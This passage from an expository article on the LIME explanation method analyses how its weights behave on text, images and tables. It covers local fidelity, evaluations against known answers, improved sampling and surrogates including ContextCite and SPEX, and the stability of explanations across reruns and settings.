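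On average, LIME deletes about half of the distinct words in each of these copies. The kernel makes copies with fewer deletions count more, which lowers the weighted average to about 30 percent at the default kernel width. A word's weight therefore describes its effect in texts that lack about that share of the original's distinct words, and many of these texts won't be grammatical.

Many text classifiers work with TF-IDF values rather than the mere presence of words. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the collection as a whole. For a model that is linear in these values, Mardaoui and Garreau found that

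$$\text{weight}_j \approx 1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \text{TF-IDF}_j$$

Here λ*ⱼ* is again the model's coefficient. Since TF-IDF values are never negative, the weight has the same sign as the coefficient. The factor is greater than 1 because the software rescales each text's values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words increases the values of those that remain. The formula assumes a wide kernel, but it also matched 100 runs of LIME with default settings on a text of 29 distinct words.

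LIME only deletes words from a text, so it can't show the effect of a word that the author didn't write. For example, a classifier may give a review a low score partly because the word "excellent" is missing, but LIME's chart will have no bar for that word. LIME can show the effect of a missing symptom in a medical table, where "no fatigue" can be a value in a fatigue column.

### Images: a patch against its replacement

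When LIME switches off a patch of an image, it has to put something in its place. The 2016 paper used grey. The current software fills the patch with its own mean colour unless the user chooses a different one, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, explain. It decides whether to switch off each patch by the equivalent of a coin toss and makes 1,000 copies by default. With a wide kernel, the weight of patch *j* is

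$$\text{weight}_j = 2\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid z_j = 1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where *zⱼ* = 1 means that the patch is showing. Each patch shows in half of the copies, so this is the mean output with the patch showing minus the mean output with it replaced. All of these copies are far from the original image. The images in the study had about 60 patches on average, so a typical copy keeps about 30 of them. A set of 1,000 copies will usually contain none that keeps as many as 45.

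Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a simple detector that returns 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. When the whole shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. When the shape extends over two patches, each gets about 0.5, and with three patches each gets about 0.25, even if one of them contains only a tiny part of the shape. The signs are correct in every case, but the size of a weight depends on where the patch boundaries fall.

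A weight also depends on how much the replacement differs from the original. For a model that is linear in the pixel values, it is

$$\text{weight}_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,\bigl(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the pixels *u* in patch *J_j*. For each pixel, λ*ᵤ* is the model's coefficient, ξ*ᵤ* is the pixel's value, and ξ̄*ᵤ* is the value that replaces it. If the two values are equal, the pixel contributes nothing. In one experiment with a handwritten digit, the model had large coefficients in the lower right corner, but LIME gave that patch a weight of zero because both the patch and its replacement were completely black.

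By default, LIME hides an image patch by replacing it with its mean colour. Because LIME forms patches from pixels of similar colour, this may barely change the image. A patch of clear sky, for example, looks almost the same after the replacement, so its weight will be close to zero however much the black box relies on the sky. A small weight may therefore mean that the patch doesn't matter, or only that the replacement hardly changed it.

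The formula for linear models also connects LIME for images with Integrated Gradients. Image-recognition networks aren't linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them by averaging the gradient along a straight line between the original image and the version with every patch replaced. Putting this average into the formula gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores over each patch. They compared the five patches with the largest positive weights under each method, dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. For small images, the overlap was 0.99 with a one-layer network, counting hidden layers, and 0.71 with a network of twelve layers. For larger photographs, it was 0.43 with MobileNetV2 and 0.35 with InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for patches chosen at random. An overlap of 0.35 means the two lists typically share two or three of their five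 patches.

The connection requires a smooth model. A random forest's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients has nothing to add up. LIME can still give its patches non-zero weights, because it compares outputs directly.

Patches cannot express a property of the whole picture, such as the sepia tint in the "retro" example of Ribeiro and colleagues, whatever colour replaces them. The replacement colour does affect the weights a user would see. The current default replaces a patch with its mean colour, which for a sepia patch is also sepia, so every copy keeps its tint. The black box still predicts "retro", and all the weights are close to zero.

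Replacing a patch with grey removes some of the picture's tint. If the black box responds to the average tint, every patch gets a positive weight roughly in proportion to its size, and a display of the top ten highlights the ten largest. The signs are correct, since greying any of these patches would make "retro" less likely. But the user would probably look in those patches for something that makes the photograph look old, and they contain nothing that the other patches lack.

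## Whether the surrogate matches the model

LIME's weights are the surrogate's coefficients, so they describe the black box only as far as the two models agree near the input. This agreement is called local fidelity, and the bar chart of weights alone doesn't show how close it is.

### Measures of local fidelity

The usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces:

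$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

Here *f̄* is the weighted average of the black box's output over the copies, and the numerator is the loss that LIME minimises. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than always returning the average scores 0. On copies that LIME didn't use for the fit, the score can fall below 0. Patel's 62 percent for the income model was an R-squared. Other researchers report the root mean squared error, the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the black box's. An error of 0.1 means the surrogate's probability is typically off by about ten percentage points.

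Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful each explanation is to the model. They warned that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

R-squared and root mean squared error both compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's on altered copies of the input. They don't show how well the surrogate would do on real inputs, or whether each weight has the right sign. They can also conflict when the black box's output hardly varies across the copies. R-squared can then be low even when the errors are tiny, while the root mean squared error will be small even if the surrogate has missed all the variation.

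### The 2016 test

To check the weights themselves, researchers need a model whose important features they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. For each set, they trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree on 1,600 reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each classifier could use at most ten words per prediction. They then explained the predictions for the other 400 reviews, using ten words per explanation and 15,000 copies per review. For both classifiers and both sets of reviews, LIME's explanations contained on average over 90 percent of the words the classifier had used.

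A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME deletes several words at once, which helped here.

But the test was easy for LIME. The classifiers used the same words that LIME switches on and off, and a logistic regression is close to linear. Each explanation also had room for at least as many words as the classifier used. If a prediction depended on four words, the explanation could list those four words and six irrelevant ones and still score 100 percent. In terms of the four tests, a high score is only partial evidence of relevance, because it ignores the order of the words. It doesn't measure direction, since a word counts as found even if its weight has the wrong sign.

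The same paper has indirect evidence for more complex classifiers, including a random forest with 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and recorded whether deleting them changed the black box's prediction. A simulated reader then used the explanation to judge whether the prediction would change. For every classifier, the reader's judgements were better with LIME than with the three alternatives. This shows that the surrogates were often good enough to predict whether the class would change, but not that they got every weight right.

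### Later tests with known answers

Tests on tables have been less favourable. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used 20 data sets and two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. The predicted probabilities of these models aren't sums of separate contributions from each feature, but their log odds are. For logistic regression,

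$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + \sum_{m} w_m x_m$$

where *P* is the predicted probability, *xₘ* is the value of feature *m* and *wₘ* is its coefficient. The product *wₘxₘ* is then the feature's true score. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had LIME explain the log odds and compared its ranking of the features, by absolute weight, with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

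LIME scored 0.50 on average for logistic regression and 0.55 for naive Bayes, while SHAP averaged 0.40 for both. LIME's scores varied widely between data sets, from 0.05 to 0.81 for logistic regression and from −0.26 to 0.91 for naive Bayes. They also varied between inputs in the same data set. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues regard the test as a sanity check. A method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to do better on a complex one, though it may still fail on a complex model after passing the test.

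The low scores, however, depend partly on how the true scores are defined. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled each numerical column to run from its minimum to its maximum, instead of centring it on its average, LIME's correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, though the models' accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because *wₘxₘ* measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, and rescaling moves the zero from the column's average to its minimum. LIME compares the input's range with the other ranges wherever zero lies. The correlation for a third method, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows, also fell, from 0.55 to 0.17. Using *wₘxₘ* as the true score also means that an absence coded as 0, such as "no fatigue", would always score zero and could never count against flu.

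The results of Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, are harder to put down to definitions. They wrote three functions in which different features matter in different regions. In the simplest, all six features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

If *x*₆ is negative, *x*₃ and *x*₄ have no effect on the output unless *x*₆ changes too. Amoukou and Brunel left *x*₆ out of the scoring and checked whether each method ranked the two active features highest. LIME identified 53 percent of the active features. Guessing would identify 40 percent, since two of the five remaining features are active. On the two more complicated functions, LIME identified 43 and 44 percent. SHAP identified 41 percent on the first function and 30 and 44 percent on the other two.

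The cause is the artefact that Garreau and von Luxburg found with their regression tree. In a wide neighbourhood, about half of the copies have *x*₆ on the other side of zero, so *x*₃ and *x*₄ get weight too.

### Two words that work together

A two-word text shows why a narrower neighbourhood would help but can't solve the whole problem. Suppose model A returns 1 only if both words are present, and model B returns 1 if at least one is present. Both return 1 for the full text, but removing one word drops A's output to 0 and leaves B's at 1.

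Consider a two-word text and two models. The first outputs 1 only if both words are present, the second outputs 1 if at least one is present, and both otherwise output 0. There are four possible copies of the text: the full text, each word alone, and the empty text. If all four count equally, the best linear surrogate gives each word a weight of 0.5 for both models, with an R-squared of 2/3. The two bar charts and fidelity scores are therefore identical, although deleting one word from the full text changes the first model's output and not the second's.

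If each missing word halves a copy's influence, the full text counts as 1, the one-word texts as 1/2 each and the empty text as 1/4. The weights then become 2/3 for model A and 1/3 for model B, closer to the true drops of 1 and 0. They get closer still if each missing word cuts the influence to a tenth. The table also includes a third model, an exclusive-or, which returns 1 if exactly one of the words is present. Its output for the full text is 0, and removing either word raises it to 1, so the drop is −1.

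| Model | True drop when one word is removed | Weight (R²), equal influence | Weight (R²), halved per missing word | Weight (R²), a tenth per missing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both words needed | 1 | 0.50 (0.67) | 0.67 (0.80) | 0.91 (0.95) |
| B: either word enough | 0 | 0.50 (0.67) | 0.33 (0.50) | 0.09 (0.17) |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.33 (0.20) | −0.82 (0.80) |

Giving more influence to samples close to the original text makes the weights better at predicting the effect of removing a single word. When all samples have equal influence, both words seem to have no effect on the exclusive-or model's output. A narrower neighbourhood gives both words negative weights, which is correct for small changes to this text.

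For model B, R-squared falls from 0.67 to 0.17 as the weights approach the correct value of zero, even though the root mean squared error improves from 0.25 to 0.08. R-squared falls because the output hardly varies in the narrow neighbourhood, which leaves little variation to reproduce. A user who chose the kernel width with the highest R-squared would pick the misleading chart.

A narrow neighbourhood has drawbacks too. In the limit, both of model B's words get a weight of zero, so a reader would not learn that removing both changes the prediction. A narrow neighbourhood also contains fewer useful copies. Of the 5,000 copies that LIME makes of a text with 30 distinct words, only about 170 lack just one word, and a surrogate that depends mostly on these will vary more from run to run.

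A linear surrogate cannot match any of the three models on all four texts, whatever influence it gives each word, unless it has an extra term for the pair of words. Knab and colleagues similarly distinguish in their survey between surrogates that can be unfaithful because the copies represent the neighbourhood poorly and those that can be unfaithful because they are too simple or use unsuitable features.

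### Copies that don't resemble real data

LIME samples features independently, so many of its copies are not plausible inputs, unlike the four texts in the example. A model may behave differently on such copies than on real data.

R-squared can't reveal this problem because it is calculated on the same kind of copies. A surrogate may closely match the black box on thousands of impossible patients and still differ from it on the few possible ones. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with tests that alter an input to check an explanation. If the black box's output for an unrealistic input is erratic, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the black box has failed.

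LIME could draw more realistic copies by keeping the correlations in the data, but features the model ignores could then get nonzero weights.

### Better sampling

Several fixes to LIME keep the linear surrogate and change only the perturbed copies of the input used to fit it. The explanation stays about as easy to read, since the chart still has one signed bar per feature.

One approach is to draw the copies close to the input instead of drawing distant copies and reducing their influence. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested LEMON, an earlier method of this kind that picks a random direction from the input and then a random distance. It chooses the distances so that a copy's chance of being drawn is proportional to the weight LIME's kernel would give it. On five data sets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, LEMON's root mean squared error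 was 47 percent lower than LIME's on average.

Shrestha and colleagues scored every method on 50,000 points per explanation, all drawn in the same way, so the errors are comparable. But those points came from the distribution that LEMON also uses for fitting. LIME's error reached 0.985 for a neural network trained on breast cancer data. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, so LIME's surrogate was presumably returning impossible probabilities for points unlike the copies it was fitted on. The size of LEMON's improvement may therefore reflect LIME's extrapolation as much as locality. Like LIME's copies, LEMON's ignore correlations between features, and they are less likely to be absurd only because they stay closer to a real input.

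*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) samples around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It takes points near the input, finds a small change to each that flips the predicted class, and then finds a small change that flips it back. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Across six data sets and three types of neural network, the best version of ABLE had a mean R-squared of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. For a network trained to predict forest cover, the scores were 0.972 for ABLE and 0.026 for LIME.

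These figures aren't directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's was small, with a radius of 0.2 on standardised features, and almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. Widening the radius to 1 lowered the average for the four versions of ABLE only from 0.908 to 0.890, so the small radius doesn't fully explain ABLE's scores, although LIME's copies spread further than even the wider radius.

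ABLE's chart is as easy to read as LIME's, but its weights describe the nearest boundary, which may be far from the input. A doctor could learn from them what separates flu from not-flu for patients somewhat like hers, but less about what raises or lowers the probability for this patient. The three most faithful versions also need the black box's gradients. The version that uses only the black box's outputs scored 0.831.

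The same comparison includes CALIME, which tries to make the copies realistic by estimating causal relations between features and preserving them. Its mean R-squared, again measured on its own neighbourhoods, was 0.612. It did much better than LIME on breast cancer data (0.911 against 0.236 for one network) but worse for all three networks trained on census incomes, so realistic copies don't seem to make a linear surrogate reliably faithful. CALIME also requires a reference data set and took nearly a minute per explanation, while LIME took a fraction of a second.

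### Curves, trees and regions

Other fixes replace the linear surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues combined LEMON's sampling with a surrogate built from hinge functions. A hinge is flat on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, as in max(0, age − 45). Adding hinges gives a bent line, and multiplying them can represent interactions between features. This method, HF-LIME, had 65 percent less error than LIME and 32 percent less than LEMON. LEMON alone reduced LIME's error by 47 percent, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

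Shrestha and colleagues write that hinges are about as interpretable as a linear model, but they didn't test this with readers. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges for a feature into a single score, which can hide the shape the hinges capture. Suppose predicted income rises with age up to 45 and falls at the same rate afterwards. One hinge measures how far a person is below 45 and another how far above, and both have a coefficient of −1. If HF-LIME adds these up, age gets a score of −2 for everyone, including a 25-year-old whose predicted income would rise with age. The reader would need to see the bent line to benefit from the better fit.

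Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared three surrogates on eight data sets. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. One surrogate was linear, and another was an ordinary decision tree. The third was a soft tree, which starts as an ordinary tree but blends the outcomes on either side of each split instead of choosing one. Four of the data sets show how much the results differed:

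| Data set | Linear, R² | Ordinary tree, R² | Soft tree, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Across all eight, R-squared ranged from 0.24 to 0.89 for the linear surrogate and from 0.52 to 0.96 for the soft tree. The linear surrogate did better only on Ames Housing. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the soft tree's improvement, and people can read a small tree as a series of if-then rules. On diabetes, the ordinary tree was much worse than the linear surrogate. No type of surrogate is best for every black box, which supports the 2016 paper's suggestion that LIME could use fidelity estimates to choose between them.

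Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the soft tree remains interpretable because a user can still trace a path from root to leaf. But other leaves also contribute to the output, unlike in an ordinary tree, where the path fully determines it. The rule the user reads therefore only approximates the surrogate, which itself approximates the black box. The soft tree's explanations can also vary more between runs, most noticeably on Digits.

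Amoukou and Brunel abandon the surrogate. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a model predicts each case without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar patterns of importance and gives every member of a group the group's average scores. On the three functions with known answers, R-LOCO found 97, 86 and 67 percent of the active features, compared with LIME's 53, 43 and 44 percent. With perfect groups it would have found 100, 100 and 94 percent, so most of its errors came from the grouping.

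R-LOCO improves on LIME in relevance and could also help with scope, because each explanation applies to a definite group. For the function that switches at *x*₆ = 0, Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict the groups, and it split first on the sign of *x*₆. Such a tree could show readers where an explanation stops applying. But R-LOCO's scores measure added error, so they don't show the direction of a feature's effect. In the flu example, R-LOCO could show that headache matters for a group of patients, but not whether it counts for or against flu.

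### Surrogates for language models

Researchers now fit surrogates like LIME's to large language models, which generate text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used them to find out which sentences of a supplied document led a model to write a particular statement. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability that the model would still produce the same statement. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate with Lasso:

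$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i} w_i v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, *p(v)* is the probability of the original statement, *wᵢ* is the sentence's weight and *b* is a constant. The surrogate predicts log odds because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities. In the two-word example with equal influence, the surrogate for model B returns 1.25 for the full text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

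Lasso works well here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and 32 altered copies of the text were enough for a good fit. Two sentences mattered, and removing both changed the log odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate was suitable.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They measured how far the log probability of the statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. They also removed random sets of sentences, predicted each result by adding up the weights of the remaining sentences, and used a rank correlation to compare the order of the predictions with the order of the actual probabilities. With only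 32 copies of the document, ContextCite matched or outperformed alternatives that used the model's attention, its gradients or the similarity between sentences. In another test, they planted an instruction in the document that changed the model's response, so they knew which text was responsible. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

These are strong results for relevance, and whole sentences are easier to interpret than isolated words. But ContextCite samples all sets of sentences with equal probability and has no kernel, so its surrogate is "local" only in that it applies to one document and one statement. It therefore can't distinguish model A from model B. Two sentences that each contain the full answer could get the same weights as two sentences that the model has to combine, even though deleting one sentence would have very different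 effects in the two cases. The rank correlation is only a partial safeguard, because a surrogate can rank most random deletions correctly and still be wrong about a particular one.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for combinations of features. In the paper's example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but hiding "never" turns the model's judgement from positive to negative. Earlier methods for finding such interactions could handle only about 20 features because the number of combinations grows so quickly, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few combinations matter, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to hide and to identify the important combinations from the model's outputs.

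SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of products. For the two-word example, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is missing. Up to a choice of signs, SPEX's form of the two models is

$$A = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1 s_2 \qquad B = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 - \tfrac14 s_1 s_2$$

Both formulas are exact. Their single-word terms are the same, so a linear surrogate that gives the words equal influence can't distinguish the models. The term for the pair has opposite signs in the two formulas.

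Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions that require combining information. They measured R-squared on 10,000 random deletions per input. For long inputs, SPEX reproduced the model's output up to 20 percent better than methods that score features separately. On one set of questions, the combinations it found agreed with the sentences human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

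The better fit requires many more queries. By the formula in the SPEX paper, an input with 1,000 features needs roughly 38,000, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a later version designed to need fewer. The better fit is also harder for the reader to use. To find the effect of removing one word from model A's text, she has to add the word's coefficient to the pair's and double the result, which gives 1. For model B, the same calculation gives 0. With LIME, she can read the effect from a single bar, but for these two models the bar would be wrong.

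## Whether the explanation stays the same

LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same input produce slightly different surrogates. An explanation can also change with a slightly different input, a different setting, or another attribution method. Not all of these changes matter for qualitative understanding. If the weight of headache falls from 0.20 to 0.18, the doctor still learns that headache counts towards flu. She learns something different if the weight turns negative or if headache drops out of the top few features.

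### Running LIME again on the same input

A LIME weight is an estimate from a random sample, like a percentage in an opinion poll. For a table with four bins per column, and with all copies counting equally, the standard error of a weight is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx s\,\sqrt{\frac{16}{3n}}$$

where *n* is the number of copies and *s* is the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the black box's. If *s* is 0.15, 5,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.005. A weight of 0.1 will then have the same sign in practically every run, but a weight of 0.0025 will have the wrong sign in about three runs out of ten. Two features with weights of 0.050 and 0.045 will swap places in about a quarter of runs. Because of the square root, halving the noise takes four times as many copies.

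Garreau and von Luxburg advise using as many copies as possible. They prove that the weights settle around fixed values, but the proof requires far more copies when the kernel is narrow, because few copies then have much influence.

Experiments show the same pattern, with the top features fairly stable and lower-ranked ones changing order. Patel ran LIME five times on each of 120 people in the census data, with 5,000 copies per run and the bins switched off. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 across all 12 features, and the median overlap between the top three features was 100 percent. These rankings use absolute weights, so they wouldn't reveal a change of sign. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten runs on each of 100 pictures, using the same patches every time. The ten most important patches scored 0.889 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means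 identical rankings.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) confirms that rankings are more stable when the features' scores are further apart. Stability also depends on the black box. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which applies LIME to models that take event logs as input, data sets with stable explanations for one type of classifier often didn't have them for the other, and the correlation was only 0.43.

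In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded which features it selected. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. On synthetic data with eight features, the top three varied from run to run.

### Ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy is to average the weights from several runs. The average of ten runs with 5,000 copies each has about as much noise as one run with 50,000, and takes the same amount of computation. Separate runs also show how much each weight varies, so the user can see which signs to distrust. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* finds that a few runs are usually enough to estimate stability, although five runs overstated how well separated the features were on one data set.

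Other remedies change LIME itself:

- S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies it needs. When it selects a feature, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up is larger than sampling noise could explain. If not, it makes more copies.
- BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which combines the estimate from the copies with a prior expectation about the weight.
- DLIME replaces the random copies with real rows from the training data. It groups the rows into clusters and fits the surrogate on the cluster nearest the input, so every run gives the same result.

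*ITL-LIME* (2025) compares these variants by the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two runs both select by the number that at least one selects. Two lists of five features that differ in one entry score 0.67. For a neural network on one data set, LIME scored 0.79 and S-LIME 0.97. For a different kind of classifier on a second data set, BayLIME scored 0.97 and S-LIME 0.95. DLIME and ITL-LIME scored 1 throughout. ITL-LIME also uses real rows, some of them from a related data set. The coefficient compares only which features are selected, so two runs could score 1 even if they gave a feature opposite signs.

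Fixing LIME's random seed also gives a perfect score, because every run is then identical, but it doesn't make any weight more accurate. DLIME uses real rows, which avoids the implausible copies that LIME generates. But there may be few real rows near the input, and a different sample of patients could produce a different explanation, which rerunning DLIME on the same data can't reveal.

A prior can hide uncertainty in a similar way. In the simplest case, BayLIME's weight is

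$$w = \frac{n\,\hat{w} + m\,w_0}{n+m}$$

where *ŵ* is the estimate from *n* copies, *w*₀ is the expected weight and *m* is the number of copies the expectation is worth. A large *m* makes the weight very stable whether or not the expectation is right. If a doctor's medical knowledge supplies *w*₀, the chart will partly show her own beliefs instead of the model's behaviour.

### Moving to a nearly identical input

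Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation can be valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there. They measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\|\le \varepsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here *e(x)* is the list of weights for input *x*, and ε is the radius of the search, which they set to 0.1. An estimate of 0 means the explanation is the same throughout the neighbourhood. No particular value counts as good, so they use the estimate only to compare methods.

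Finding the worst neighbour requires a new explanation for every candidate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow. They tested LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on standard tabular data sets, including Boston house prices. For COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, they used logistic regression and compared real cases with one another because most of its features are categorical. They also used LIME, SHAP and gradient methods to explain a neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

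Two almost identical inputs in the Boston data had considerably different explanations. Adding slight noise to an image of a digit barely changed the network's predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods tested on digits. In a two-dimensional illustration, LIME's and SHAP's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network.

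The estimates for LIME are hard to compare with those for gradient methods. The search for the worst case used 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for gradient methods, and the smaller search is more likely to miss it, which makes LIME look more stable. But if LIME makes new random copies for each input, sampling noise makes it look less stable. When two inputs are 0.001 apart, a difference of 0.007 between their explanations from noise alone gives a ratio of 7. The estimate also measures only the size of a change, so it doesn't distinguish a weight that grew from one that changed sign.

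### Jumps at the edges of bins

For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas show why similar inputs can get very different explanations. With the default bins, the copies LIME makes and the weights it gives them depend only on which bins the input falls into. Two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, which Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed on a model of wine quality. But if two inputs lie on either side of a bin boundary, their explanations can differ greatly, however close the inputs are. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could account for the instability Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

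These jumps occur even when the black box is linear. For *f*(*x*) = *x* on data from −10 to 10, the weight is −3.33 just below zero and +3.33 just above it. Between inputs of −0.01 and 0.01, the black box's output changes by 0.02, while the weight changes by 6.67. The Lipschitz ratio is zero for two inputs in the same bin, but here it is over 300, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach the bin edge from opposite sides.

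When a table has many columns, it is common for at least one feature to cross an edge. Suppose each of 12 unrelated features rises by one percentile. Each has three edges, so it has a 3 percent chance of crossing one, and the chance that at least one feature crosses an edge is about 31 percent. If the black box's output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, only the weights of the features that cross an edge will change, but if features interact, the other weights can change too.

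Without bins, LIME doesn't have this problem. In C-LIME, the version that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the weight is an average slope over a cloud of points around the input. Moving the input slightly replaces only a small part of the cloud, so the average changes gradually.

### Changing a setting

A weight's sign can also depend on the kernel width. Suppose a classifier gives a two-word text a probability of 0.6, either word alone 0.7, and the empty text 0.2. If each missing word multiplies a copy's influence by *r*, both words get the weight

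$$\text{weight} = \frac{(0.6-0.7) + r\,(0.7-0.2)}{1+r}$$

The first bracket is a word's effect when the other word is present, and the second is its effect when the other word is missing. When all copies count equally, *r* is 1 and the weight is +0.20. At *r* = 0.1 the weight is −0.05, and the sign changes at *r* = 0.2. The negative weight correctly predicts that deleting one word will raise the output, while the positive weight describes the average effect over all four texts. A reader who doesn't know the kernel width can't tell which of these the chart shows.

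Garreau and von Luxburg found such sign changes on the wine data. They also proved that all weights shrink to zero as the kernel narrows and settle at fixed values as it widens. They therefore recommend a wide kernel, and they consider LIME's default width for tables satisfactory because it avoids the range in which weights vanish. But the default is stable because it gives distant copies considerable influence.

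Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest's predictions on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. When they halved the kernel width, 20 percent of the weights in the explanations changed sign. They don't report how large these weights were. Some were probably close to zero, where sampling noise alone can reverse a sign, so the share of large weights that changed sign may be much smaller.

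When the bins are off, how far LIME's copies spread is a separate setting. Zhang and colleagues built their synthetic data from six regions, each with its own rule. In one region, LIME's top three features were mostly ones that determine which region a point belongs to. When they drew the copies from a cloud a tenth as wide, the explanation changed, and LIME mostly found the three features that decide the class within that region.

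Patel changed the data instead of LIME, replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the same random forest. He used three, five or ten ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. He judged whether the change in the weight LIME gave to age was meaningful by comparing it with the typical change from rerunning LIME on the original data. It was larger in only two of the six cases, both with three ranges. LIME's feature rankings also changed less than they did between reruns, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The explanations were steady partly because the same random copies were used before and after the change.

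Without the comparison with reruns, all six cases would have looked like effects of the new age ranges. The same check would help with the German Credit result by showing how many signs change even when the kernel width stays the same.

### Switching to another attribution method

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most counted different top features, a different feature order or opposite signs as disagreement. All but one thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods. What they called disagreement is therefore close to a change in the explanation's qualitative message.

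Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that both explanations include. Sign agreement also requires the signs to match:

$$\text{SignAgreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists with the same sign}}{k}$$

Rank agreement requires the same position instead of the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one method lists sneezing (+), headache (+) and "no fatigue" (−), and another lists sneezing (+), "no fatigue" (+) and headache (+). Feature agreement is 1 and sign agreement is 2/3, but only sneezing has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3.

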